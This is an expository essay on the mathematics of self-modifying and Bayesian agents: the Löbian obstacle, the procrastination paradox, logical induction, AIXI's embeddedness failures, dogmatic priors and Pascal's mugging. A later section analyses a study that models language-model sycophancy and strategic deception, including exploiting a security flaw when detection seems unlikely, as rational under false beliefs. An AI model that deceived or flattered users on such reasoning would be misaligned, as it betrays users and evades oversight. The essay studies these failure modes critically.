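*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose our chess program reasons in a system T and plays a move only if T proves that the move is safe. It considers a successor that follows the same rule on a much faster processor. The program can infer that T will have proved the safety of any move the successor plays. To conclude that the move will be safe, it needs T to prove "if T proves this move safe, then it is safe" for every move the successor might consider. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for moves that it can prove safe anyway. The successor might consider some blunders,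 which T cannot prove safe unless T is unreliable.

The program could examine every position itself, but then it would have done all the successor's computation in advance. If it doesn't, it has to reject a successor that differs from it only in speed, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

The program can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let each later system add the same axiom about the one before. A program that uses T₁ can go from "T₀ proves this move safe" to "this move is safe", so it can approve a successor that uses T₀. A chain of successors that starts at T₃ then runs as follows:

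| Version | System it reasons in | Strongest system on the list it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₃ | T₂ |
| 2 | T₂ | T₁ |
| 3 | T₁ | T₀ |
| 4 | T₀ | None |

The designers could start at T₁₀₀ instead, but this would still fix the number of improvements in advance. Even if each version had a faster processor than the last, it would be able to justify fewer further changes.

Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the obstacle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of at most k symbols. Suppose a system can show, for every large enough k, that a statement is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Then, for large enough k, the system can prove the statement in at most k symbols.

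The same paper uses the theorem to establish trust between two copies of a program. They play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each copy cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the other will. The theorem guarantees that both find the proof and cooperate if k is large enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This works because finding the proof makes the copies cooperate. The chess program cannot use the same method, because proving that a move is safe does not make it safe.

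### The button that no version presses

Designers might try to keep the chain of successors going by giving each version an axiom that the next version's system is reliable, without weakening that system. The procrastination paradox shows how this can fail.

In one example, an agent has an endless series of versions, one for each day, and any of them can press a button. Utility is 1 if some version eventually presses it, no matter when, and 0 if none does. Each version presses the button unless it can prove that a later version will.

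Monday's version knows that Tuesday's version follows the same rule and will therefore either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. Monday's version trusts that proof, so it concludes that some later version will press the button, and leaves the button alone. Tuesday's version reasons in the same way about Wednesday's, and so on forever. Every version has proved that the utility will be 1, but no version ever presses the button, so the utility is 0.

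Each version's proof depends on the next version's, without end. A deadline would solve this. If the button stops working after Friday, Friday's version cannot pass the job on, so it presses the button. A penalty for delay would also solve it. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing now is worth 1 and waiting until tomorrow is worth at most 0.9. If each handover has a one per cent chance of losing the button for good, waiting is worth at most 0.99. The paradox therefore arises only if the future is endless, waiting carries no penalty and the agent completely trusts later versions.

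A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, finds the paradox hard to take seriously because many reasoning systems fail on infinite decision problems, and the commenter thinks it unreasonable to require correct answers to them. The paradox is indeed a weak forecast of how real machines will fail. But it exposes a fault in the trust axioms, because in every version the system proves something false about a button, and a system that can do that is a poor basis for approving rewrites.

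Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show that in a model based on formal logic, straightforward designs either allow an agent to put off an important task for ever or prevent it from justifying even obviously safe rewrites. In the abstract that MIRI published with the paper (2014), they argue that these problems matter beyond their model, and they offer only partial solutions. One possible repair, a counter that must go down with every handover, stops the endless deferral, but a simple countdown also limits the number of successors.

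### Trust without certainty

An expected-utility agent works with probabilities, so it doesn't have to prove that its successor is reliable. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Standard probability theory creates a different problem, because it assumes an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent would learn nothing by thinking longer, so it would have no use for a successor that thinks faster.

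Logical induction drops this assumption. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not proved or refuted, and revises them as it computes. For example, it might give a probability of 0.1 to the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7, until it computes that digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats these probabilities as prices for bets, and requires that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

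They prove that such an agent comes to trust its future beliefs, expecting to change its mind only for good reasons. Suppose it now thinks a statement unlikely. Roughly speaking, it still gives the statement a probability of at least 95 per cent on the condition that it will later give it more than 95 per cent.

This trust has to allow for sentences like "tomorrow I will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". The sentence is true if tomorrow's probability is below 0.5 and false otherwise, so it deserves a high probability in the first case and a low one in the second. Given that the future probability will be exactly 0.5, a logical inductor therefore gives the sentence a very low probability. Given only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it gives the sentence a probability of roughly 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017),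 a shorter paper on the method, includes this limited precision in its statement of the self-trust result.

The theorem concerns the same inductor after more computation, so it does not cover a successor with a different design. It also holds only in the long run, and Demski and colleagues warn that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Accurate beliefs also do not guarantee good actions, since a robot that rightly trusts its future beliefs about the bridge may still value a late delivery at 0.7.

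Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of choices instead. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. They prove theorems for agents that follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its present observation.

The simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. If its expected utility depends only on its behaviour, and not on the code that produces it, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could directly choose whatever behaviour the modification would produce. But this agent has already worked out every later choice, so it never has to trust a successor it cannot predict.

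An agent that makes each choice separately does need such trust, and it may also fail to coordinate with itself. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice and chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it believes its other choice is red with probability q, it expects 5q dollars from red and 10(1 − q) dollars from green. It therefore chooses red if q is above 2/3, and would gain from a modification that made it choose green both times.

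Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. Their most realistic theorem also assumes that each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation. Before it knows what it will later choose, the agent must also expect that choice to be at least as good as the best one available. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that the assumption almost violates the Vingean Principle.

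*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned working note, relaxes this last assumption. If the agent's estimate falls short by ε, it can prefer a self-modification, but by at most ε. One such modification may be harmless, but Tětek and colleagues' result on choice errors is a reason for caution if the agent modifies itself repeatedly.

### Testing successors instead

Programmers usually test new software without proving that it will work. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent named after Schmidhuber's design, also tests its rewrites instead of proving that they will work. An expected-utility agent can treat test results as evidence about its successor, so the Löbian obstacle gives little reason to expect real self-improving systems to stop improving.

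An agent that rewrites itself many times might accept each rewrite on evidence that is too weak for the number of rewrites it makes. Suppose that testing leaves a 0.3 per cent chance that a rewrite has a lasting fault. That may be an acceptable risk for one rewrite, but after a thousand, the chance that none has such a fault is 0.997 to the power 1,000, or about 5 per cent, if the risks are independent. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, the agent would need to reduce the risk of each rewrite to about 0.001 per cent. Ordinary testing can rarely show that a risk is so small, especially if the successor will face situations that the tests left out.

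This is the best argument for formal proofs, though they don't eliminate the risk, because the axioms about the hardware and the environment still depend on evidence. Demski and colleagues also note that an agent cannot learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because it cannot observe all the consequences in a finite time. Designers could keep the procedure that checks rewrites fixed and let the agent improve only its other parts. No version would then have to approve a new checking procedure, but the agent could not improve the existing one.

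### An agent that leaves itself out of the world

An agent needs a world model that can contain agents like itself in order to judge a successor. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties of building such a model. The model has to fit inside the world it describes, and the agent must reason about itself as a physical part of that world. Traditional theories place the agent outside its environment, so it doesn't need to think about its own parts.

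AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, is of this traditional kind. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is simulating them. AIXI assumes nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. If it controlled the delivery robot, it could learn that driving into the river makes the camera go dark and the rewards stop, but it could not represent river water damaging its computer and leaving a different policy in control. None of the computable environments it considers can contain AIXI, because AIXI is uncomputable.

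Wyeth and Hutter study a direct fix they call joint AIXI, which treats its own actions as data and uses the same programs to predict both its actions and its observations. They test it in an environment where the reward always equals the agent's last action, either 0 or 1. A person would see the pattern within a few steps, but for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match the action.

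This happens because joint AIXI gives more weight to programs that predict the agent's actions well, even if they predict the rewards badly. Ordinary AIXI does not predict its own actions, so it avoids this problem. If it gives the copying environment a prior probability of 1/1,000, it gives any run of correct copies a probability of at least 1/1,000, however long the run is. The probability it gives to an error in the next copy must therefore approach zero as the run continues. For joint AIXI, the probability of the whole run can shrink towards zero.

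This result assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and might never produce a harmful sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would behave well in practice. They also show that joint AIXI learns any deterministic environment if it rescales its predictions so that the probabilities add up to 1. It is an open question whether this works for environments with random outcomes.

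Meulemans and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain what an agent can gain by including itself in its hypotheses. In a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin, the twin may be running a similar policy, so the agent's own choice is evidence about the twin's. An embedded Bayesian agent can represent this connection because each of its hypotheses describes the agent and the environment together, whereas an agent that treats its policy as independent of its environment misses it. They add that joint AIXI does not fully solve the problem, because it is probably too hard to compute to fall within its own class of hypotheses.

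In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) define intelligence for an agent that its environment computes and can modify. In their most extreme version, the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this theory is useful, because it assumes so little.

They are more hopeful about reflective AIXI, which researchers at MIRI developed earlier. Its hypotheses include machines that can consult an oracle about the behaviour of other such machines. The agent is itself one of these machines, so it can include itself in its world model without contradiction. A computer can approximate the oracle by repeatedly revising its answers. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement. An agent that can already complete any calculation does not need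 a successor that thinks faster, so it never faces the chess program's problem.

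## A learner whose beliefs keep it from finding its mistake

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the wrong universal prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy, however poor, even though AIXI has unlimited computing power. Such a prior, which they call dogmatic, assigns high probability to an environment that looks ordinary as long as the agent follows one particular policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates from it.

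The same thing can happen to a much simpler agent. Suppose an agent is in a room where it earns a reward of 0.2 per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, staying there for ever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The room has a door, and opening it would earn the agent 1 per step from then on, which is worth 10. But the agent's prior gives a probability of 0.9 to the hypothesis that opening the door brings zero reward for ever. The agent therefore values opening the door at 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, and stays where it is. It would open the door only if it gave that hypothesis a probability below 0.8, because at 0.8 opening the door is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, the same as staying.

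Waiting does not lower that probability, because both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.2 for every step in the room, so Bayes's rule multiplies their probabilities by the same number. After a million steps the agent still thinks ruin is 90 per cent likely. A faster planner would only reach the same answer sooner. If the agent could rewrite itself, it would reject a successor that would open the door, because by its own calculation that successor is worth 1 and its current policy is worth 2.

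Checking the agent's predictions would not reveal the error either, because everything it predicts about the room comes true. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's estimate of how much reward its own policy will earn converges to the correct value. But AIXI may never learn how much reward other actions would earn.

The agent stays in the room only because it expects ruin to last and cannot learn what is behind the door without opening it. If a bad door meant five steps without reward and then a return to the room, trying it would be worth about 2.06, and the agent would open it. With six steps, the value would fall to 1.96, and the agent would stay. A camera that could see under the door and was right 80 per cent of the time could also change the decision. One reassuring look would lower the probability of ruin from 0.9 to 0.69, which is low enough for the agent to open the door. Some self-improvements,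 such as better sensors, could therefore correct this mistake. Leike and Hutter's prior prevents this too, because using the camera is itself a departure from the favoured policy unless that policy includes it.

### How bad a universal prior can be

Leike and Hutter's proof uses similar arithmetic, with all computable environments in place of the two hypotheses about the door. They scale values so that the best possible future is worth 1, and choose a small number ε. The dogmatic prior gives a weight of 1/2 to the punishing environment and ε/2 to an ordinary universal mixture, an average over all computable environments. Both predict the same observations while the agent follows the favoured policy, so the probability of the punishing environment stays at 1/(1 + ε). Any departure is then worth at most ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.1, the probability is 0.91 and the bound is 0.09, and the agent conforms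 as long as it expects the policy to be worth more than 0.1.

In one example, the agent earns 1 for every digit it predicts correctly in a sequence of zeros and ones. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than random guessing. The choice of prior matters much less for a system that only predicts. Changing the machine language that defines the universal prior adds at most a fixed number of errors, because the system keeps receiving evidence from the sequence whatever it predicts. No such limit holds for AIXI, because the evidence it receives depends on how it acts.

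AIXI is still optimal when judged by its own prior, but this doesn't help if the prior is the problem. By another standard, a policy is optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that every policy meets this standard if the class includes all computable environments, because for any policy and any rival, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine language.

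Leike and Hutter agree that dogmatic priors are unnatural, but nobody has found a definition of a natural machine language that would exclude them. Designers could require a short translation between their chosen language and some reference language, but then they would have to justify the reference language. This requirement may also fail to exclude dogmatic priors, because with ε at 1/1,000, programs written for the ordinary machine need only about ten extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself, by pairing every environment with a copy that punishes departures and giving the copy much more weight.

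One exception is an agent that cares only about the next reward. It succeeds in the digit task under any universal prior, because no later punishment can deter it. Leike and Hutter also exempt a class of environments where the agent can always get back to where it was, provided it looks further and further ahead as time passes.

No designer would deliberately install the prior from the proof. The agent in the room is more worrying because its prior gives the truth a probability of one in ten, which is not extreme.

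### Making the agent open the door

One remedy is to make the agent explore even when doing so doesn't maximize its expected utility. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that acts on its prior most of the time but has phases in which it does whatever it expects to learn most from. Its average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero in every computable environment, whatever universal prior it started with. This guarantee requires the agent's planning horizon to grow more slowly than its age. The agent must also explore a great deal, including by taking actions it considers likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

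Thompson sampling explores less deliberately. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, does what would be best if that hypothesis were true, and after a while draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a version in which the period between draws is long enough to cover most of the discounted weight of the future. With γ at 0.9, 22 steps cover about 90 per cent of that weight. If the agent in the room drew every 22 steps, with a one in ten chance each time of drawing the hypothesis that the door is good, it would open the door after about 200 steps on average.

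Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the value of Thompson sampling and the best value still available shrinks to zero, as long as the true environment is in the countable class being considered. They give no rate, and they accept that the result sounds better than it is. They write that an agent with this guarantee has to explore all the traps because "they might contain hidden treasure", so it will eventually open the door even if the door really is ruinous. After that, every action earns nothing, so every action is optimal and the guarantee is still met.

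Discounting makes the danger look small in advance. Under the agent's prior, Thompson sampling is worth about 1.89, compared with 2 for staying put. The agent believes that Thompson sampling will probably end in zero reward forever, but the difference is only 0.11 because this would usually happen so late that it hardly counts.

A stronger result limits the agent's total loss of reward. Leike and colleagues show that the loss per step goes to zero if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Roughly, an agent that behaves badly for a long time and then switches to the best policy must lose almost nothing by the delay. This condition excludes ruinous doors, and it is strict even without them, because with a fixed discount factor recovery has to become faster as time passes. It is easier to meet if the agent's horizon grows.

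Exploration can be wasteful even where nothing is dangerous. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.99, one of 100 others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. A Bayesian agent with γ = 0.9 pulls the 0.99 lever forever, so over 100 pulls it gets 1 less reward than it would from the best lever. Leike and colleagues calculate that Thompson sampling tries about half of the other levers before it finds the best one, so it loses about 50. Thompson sampling also doesn't remove all influence of the prior. If a Thompson-sampling agent's whole mixture counts as one of its hypotheses, with a prior probability of 0.999, then on 999 draws in 1,000 it acts just as the Bayesian agent would.

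Designers also have to make sure that any exploration they add stays in place, because a self-modifying agent may delete it, as the chess program deleted its random moves.

### When every hypothesis is false

One of the hypotheses about the door was true, so opening it once would have shown which. An agent whose hypotheses are all false may stay wrong however much it experiments. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes the strategies and beliefs such an agent can settle on. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent's strategy is optimal given its belief, and its belief gives probability only to the hypotheses that best fit the data produced by that strategy.

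To measure fit, they use the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If action a leads to observation y with true probability Q(y | a), and hypothesis θ gives it probability Q_θ(y | a), the divergence for that action is

Σ Q(y | a) × ln [Q(y | a) / Q_θ(y | a)], summed over all y.

The divergence is zero if the hypothesis gives the right probabilities, and positive otherwise. The best-fitting hypotheses have the lowest average divergence, with each action weighted by how often the agent takes it. A change in behaviour can therefore change which false hypothesis fits best.

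Esponda and Pouzo take one example from a story by Tversky and Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises them, and then watches them perform again. The two performances are independent, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so feedback has no effect. But the instructor assumes that without feedback the second performance would be as good as the first, apart from noise. If the instructor gives honest feedback, praised students start at 0.80 on average and fall back to 0, while criticised students rise from −0.80 to 0. The instructor concludes that praise lowers performance by 0.80 and criticism raises it by 0.80.

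The instructor dislikes giving dishonest feedback, but wants good second performances. Suppose the instructor loses utility equal to twice the size of the performance when criticising a good one or praising a bad one. The instructor then starts to criticise good performances up to 0.80. The resulting data support the belief that criticism works better than praise, which pushes the limit higher until it settles at about 0.88. At that limit, the instructor criticises 81 per cent of students and believes that praise lowers performance by 1.43 and criticism raises it by 0.33.

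This instructor still praises nearly one student in five, so has plenty of experience with both kinds of feedback. A little random exploration, such as tossing a coin to decide the feedback for one student in twenty, would lower the limit only to about 0.79. Tossing a coin for every student would remove the error, because praised and criticised students would then start from the same average. A richer set of hypotheses would remove it without any coin tosses. If the instructor could also learn how strongly the first performance predicts the second, ordinary data would be enough to find that it does not, and that feedback has no effect.

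Esponda and Pouzo's main result is that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They do not show that it must converge. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends the result to agents that never stop switching between actions. Under a condition on how well the data identify the agent's beliefs, the result holds as long as the frequency of each action converges.

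### An agent that treats agreement and correction as opposites

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to language models in *Epistemic Traps*. They argue that sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), confidently stating falsehoods and strategic deception can all be rational given a false world model, and that better rewards may therefore not remove them.

In one model of sycophancy, an agent can agree with a user's false statement or correct it, and it then receives approval or disapproval. Agreeing wins approval with probability p_S, and correcting wins it with probability p_H. The agent does not know these probabilities, and all its hypotheses assume that if agreeing wins approval with probability θ, correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ. It therefore treats every approval of a correction as evidence against agreeing, and every disapproval of one as evidence for agreeing.

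The best-fitting θ is then the share of all steps that count in favour of agreeing. If the agent agrees a fraction π of the time, that share is

θ* = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H),

and the agent prefers to agree if θ* is above 0.5.

Suppose that agreement wins approval 60 per cent of the time and correction 90 per cent. An agent that always corrects finds θ* = 0.1 and keeps correcting, while one that always agrees finds θ* = 0.6 and keeps agreeing, though correcting would win approval more often. Forcing the second agent to correct one user in ten gives θ* = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it still prefers to agree, even though it sees 90 per cent of its corrections win approval. It comes to prefer correcting only if it has to correct more than one user in five.

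| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Agent that learns the two rates separately and samples both enough | Agent with the one-number model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | Agrees | Agrees |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | Corrects | Corrects |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | Corrects | Either, depending on its past |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Corrects | Keeps switching |

In the last row, each action makes the other look better. Xu and colleagues say no equilibrium exists, which is true if the agent has to settle on a single action. Under Esponda and Pouzo's definition, there is an equilibrium in which the agent agrees a quarter of the time, which makes θ* exactly 0.5.

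To cover cases of this kind, Xu and colleagues use a broader idea, Berk-Nash rationalizability. An action is rationalizable if it belongs to a set in which every action is the best response to some belief that best fits data from actions in the same set. Under certain assumptions about learning, anything that the agent keeps doing in the long run is rationalizable. They therefore call an AI system safe only if none of its rationalizable actions is unsafe. In this model, sycophancy is not rationalizable only if correction wins approval more than half of the time and agreement less than half. The threshold is half because the agent assumes that the two probabilities add up to 1. If it assumed that they added up to 1.2, the threshold would be 0.6.

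Their model of deception works like the door. The honest action is worth 10, while deception is worth 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it fails. Deception therefore has the higher expected utility if the probability of detection is below (100 − 10)/(100 + 100) = 0.45. The agent considers only a limited range of detection probabilities. It deceives however often it fails if the whole range lies below 0.45, and never deceives if the whole range lies above. If the range includes values on both sides of 0.45 and the true probability is above 0.45, an agent that keeps deceiving learns that honesty is better and turns honest. But an honest agent gets no evidence about the risk, so its observations can't rule out a more optimistic belief that would justify deceiving again.

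### What the language models did

Xu and colleagues tested six language models, including Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 Nano, in more than 1.5 million interactions. They did not train the models. Each model learned only from a record in its prompt of its last ten actions and their results.

In the sycophancy game, users made false claims, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct them. A program then gave a random satisfaction score of 0 or 1, with one approval rate for agreeing and another for correcting. Xu and colleagues tried 100 combinations of the two rates, with ten runs of 50 steps for each, and measured behaviour in the last fifth of each run. The models rarely agreed when only correction had a high approval rate, and nearly always agreed when only agreement did. Results varied widely between runs when both rates were high, and the models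 switched between agreeing and correcting most often when both were low.

This pattern fits the theory, but it would also fit agents that track the two approval rates separately. An agent that repeats an action after approval and changes it after disapproval will switch on 80 per cent of steps if each action wins approval a fifth of the time. If both approval rates are high, an agent may settle on agreeing because it never tries correcting, like the agent that never tries the door. Xu and colleagues compare their predictions with those for an agent given the true rates. No one would expect a model with a ten-step record to have learned those rates, so the comparison does little to show that the models confuse agreement with quality.

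A better test would give a model a prepared record of 90 agreements, 54 of them approved, and 10 corrections, 9 of them approved. An agent with the one-number model would agree, and an agent that estimated the two rates separately would correct. Researchers could also ask the model for both rates and check whether they add up to 1.

The deception game is weaker evidence because the models' beliefs came from the prompts. The models chose between exploiting a security flaw and reporting it, with the payoffs above, while Xu and colleagues varied the true probability of detection from 0 to 1. Xu and colleagues told models in the "overconfident" condition that they put the risk below 10 per cent and "rarely update this belief, even after failures", and told those in the "pessimistic" condition that they put it above 90 per cent. The overconfident models exploited the flaw nearly every time, even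 when detection was almost certain, and the pessimistic ones almost never did, even when there was no risk. A third group, told to keep its estimate between 10 and 60 per cent, exploited the flaw less often as detection became more likely, though often without stopping altogether.

The models mostly followed their prompts. That result is useful for understanding prompts, but it reveals little about the beliefs models acquire in training and cannot support the claim that fixed beliefs explain deception in deployed systems. The mathematics, which does not depend on the experiments, shows that an agent with these false beliefs would behave this way, but it does not establish whether any language model has them.

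Xu and colleagues propose restricting what the agent can believe. For example, designers might build a separate risk assessor that cannot report a low probability of detection, or remove the parts of a network that represent one. In effect, they would deliberately give the agent a dogmatic prior. This could work if designers know in advance which action the agent should never take, but the agent would refuse that action even if they were wrong about it. The method also depends on the payoffs. If successful deception were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold would rise from 0.45 to 0.9, and an agent that put the probability of detection at 0.89 would deceive. A belief that restrains an agent now may not be pessimistic enough once the agent is more capable and has more to gain.

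### Choosing without a prior

Some decision rules need no prior probabilities, so a bad prior cannot mislead an agent that uses them. *On Problem Specification and Self-Referential Claims* (Dennis, 2023) discusses two that designers already use when they cannot describe part of a problem in detail. One chooses the policy with the best worst case. The other minimises the largest possible regret, where regret is how much less a policy earns than the best policy would have earned in the same circumstances.

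The worst-case rule and the regret rule lead to opposite choices about the door. The worst case is 2 if the agent stays and 0 if it opens the door, so under the worst-case rule it stays. If it stays and the door is good, its regret is 10 − 2 = 8. If it opens the door and is ruined, its regret is only 2, so under the regret rule it opens the door. Neither rule uses the probability of ruin, so an agent following the regret rule would open the door even if it had good evidence that ruin was 99.9 per cent likely.

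Dennis argues that such rules are sometimes more than a temporary fix, and gives an example in which a Bayesian designer does best by building a non-Bayesian agent. This is because a suitable prior would take an impractical amount of detail to write out, while an instruction to prepare for the worst is short.

He also applies the regret rule in a training method called PAIRED. One program designs mazes, and two agents try to solve them. The designer's score is the difference between the two agents' rewards, which estimates regret. It therefore scores well by building mazes that one agent can solve and the other cannot yet. A designer trained only to minimise the agent's reward tends to build impossible mazes, from which the agent learns nothing. In tests on unfamiliar mazes, only the agents trained with PAIRED could still solve them as the mazes got harder.

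Both rules still need a list of possibilities to take the worst case over, as do agents that prepare for the worst of a set of probability distributions. An agent with the wrong list can be as badly off as before. Under every hypothesis the instructor can consider, a good performance would repeat itself without feedback, so preparing for the worst of them would not lead the instructor to doubt this.

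## A very small probability of a very large payoff

The instructor stayed wrong about praise because the truth was not among the available hypotheses. An agent with a universal prior avoids this problem in any computable world, because its prior includes every computable hypothesis. But these include hypotheses in which a trivial act decides the fate of an astronomical number of people.

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who takes advantage of this. The stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes, and the stranger's number, which has a fourth arrow, is far larger.

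A very short program can compute such a number, so the universal prior does not make the threat improbable enough. Suppose each extra arrow adds ten bits to the hypothesis. Its probability falls by a factor of about a thousand with each arrow, while the number of people rises from 27 to 7.6 trillion and then to the tower. Describing the magic powers takes many more bits, but that number of bits stays the same however many people the stranger threatens.

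*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) puts numbers on a similar case. A mugger who has forgotten his gun meets Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that even a chance of heaven makes belief in God worthwhile. Bostrom's Pascal maximises expected utility, which he measures in happy days and which has no upper limit. He assigns a probability of one in 10 quadrillion to the mugger having magic powers and keeping any promise, however generous. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in exchange for his wallet. The expected value of that promise is 100 happy days, and the contents of the wallet are worth one, so Pascal hands it over.

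Pascal's loss depends on both his probabilities and his utilities. A limit on his utility would protect him, and so would probabilities that fell as fast as the promised payoffs grew. Early in the conversation, he does give larger promises lower probabilities. He allows a one in 1,000 chance that the mugger would repay 100 livres, but a much lower chance for 20,000. He later gives every magical promise the same probability, which may be a mistake.

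Some readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that paying might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them. This objection works only if the two possibilities cancel exactly. If people carry out their threats even slightly more often than they do the opposite, the difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 outweighs everything else the agent cares about. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the mugger's magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and a minute chance that an everyday action affects humanity's fate.

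### No expected utility at all

The mathematician Peter de Blanc showed that the trouble arises even if nobody makes a threat. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, assumes the following:

- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and a program can calculate from the environment's description a positive number that this probability never falls below. The universal prior meets this condition.
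- Utility depends only on the agent's endless sequence of observations.
- Utility has no upper limit, and a program can confirm this. For any number, some finite run of observations, consistent with what the agent has already seen, guarantees at least that much utility.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit in the same sense, the expected utility is always undefined. An agent that calculated an infinite expected utility for every policy could not choose between them either.

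The proof uses a function B(n), the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs before halting. No program can compute B, and B exceeds any computable function infinitely often. For each program that halts, de Blanc constructs an environment that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and then delivers observations worth at least the program's output. This construction is computable, so a computable function limits how improbable the environments become. B exceeds that function infinitely often, so infinitely many environments have a utility of at least 1/p, where p is the probability of the environment. Each of these adds at least p × 1/p = 1 to the expected utility, so the sum cannot converge.

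Experience does not solve this problem, because the constructed environments agree with every observation so far and Bayes's rule never lowers their probability. These environments also give their large payoffs regardless of what the agent does, so the expected utility of ignoring a mugger is no better defined than that of paying.

De Blanc doubts the second condition, which he compares to caring about your perception of your family and friends instead of about them. The theorem does not cover agents with utilities over states of the world, though some of them may have the same problem. He suggests using an uncomputable utility function or dropping some computable environments, but thinks the simplest solution may be to bound the utility function. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), he had already proved for a simpler setting that a computable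 utility function always gives finite expected utilities if it is bounded, and never does if it is unbounded.

### A choice that reverses with every improvement

A real agent can consider only finitely many hypotheses, so it always gets an answer. Suppose it can accept or refuse a gamble, and refusing has utility 0. If hypothesis n is true, accepting has utility (−3)ⁿ. Hypothesis n has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so it contributes (−1.5)ⁿ to the expected utility of accepting.

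| Hypotheses considered | Total probability covered | Contribution of the newest | Expected utility | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −1.5 | −1.5 | Refuse |
| 2 | 75% | 2.25 | 0.75 | Accept |
| 3 | 87.5% | −3.375 | −2.625 | Refuse |
| 4 | 93.75% | 5.0625 | 2.4375 | Accept |

Each improvement reverses the agent's choice and changes its estimate by more than the previous one did. With ten hypotheses, the agent has covered 99.9 per cent of the probability and its estimate is 34.0. Adding the eleventh, which has a probability of one in 2,048, changes the estimate to −52.5.

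The reversals may not show up in tests. If each upgrade adds two hypotheses, an agent that starts with two will accept after every upgrade, with growing confidence, while an agent that starts with one will always refuse. The two agents have the same prior and the same utility function, yet further computation will never bring them to agree.

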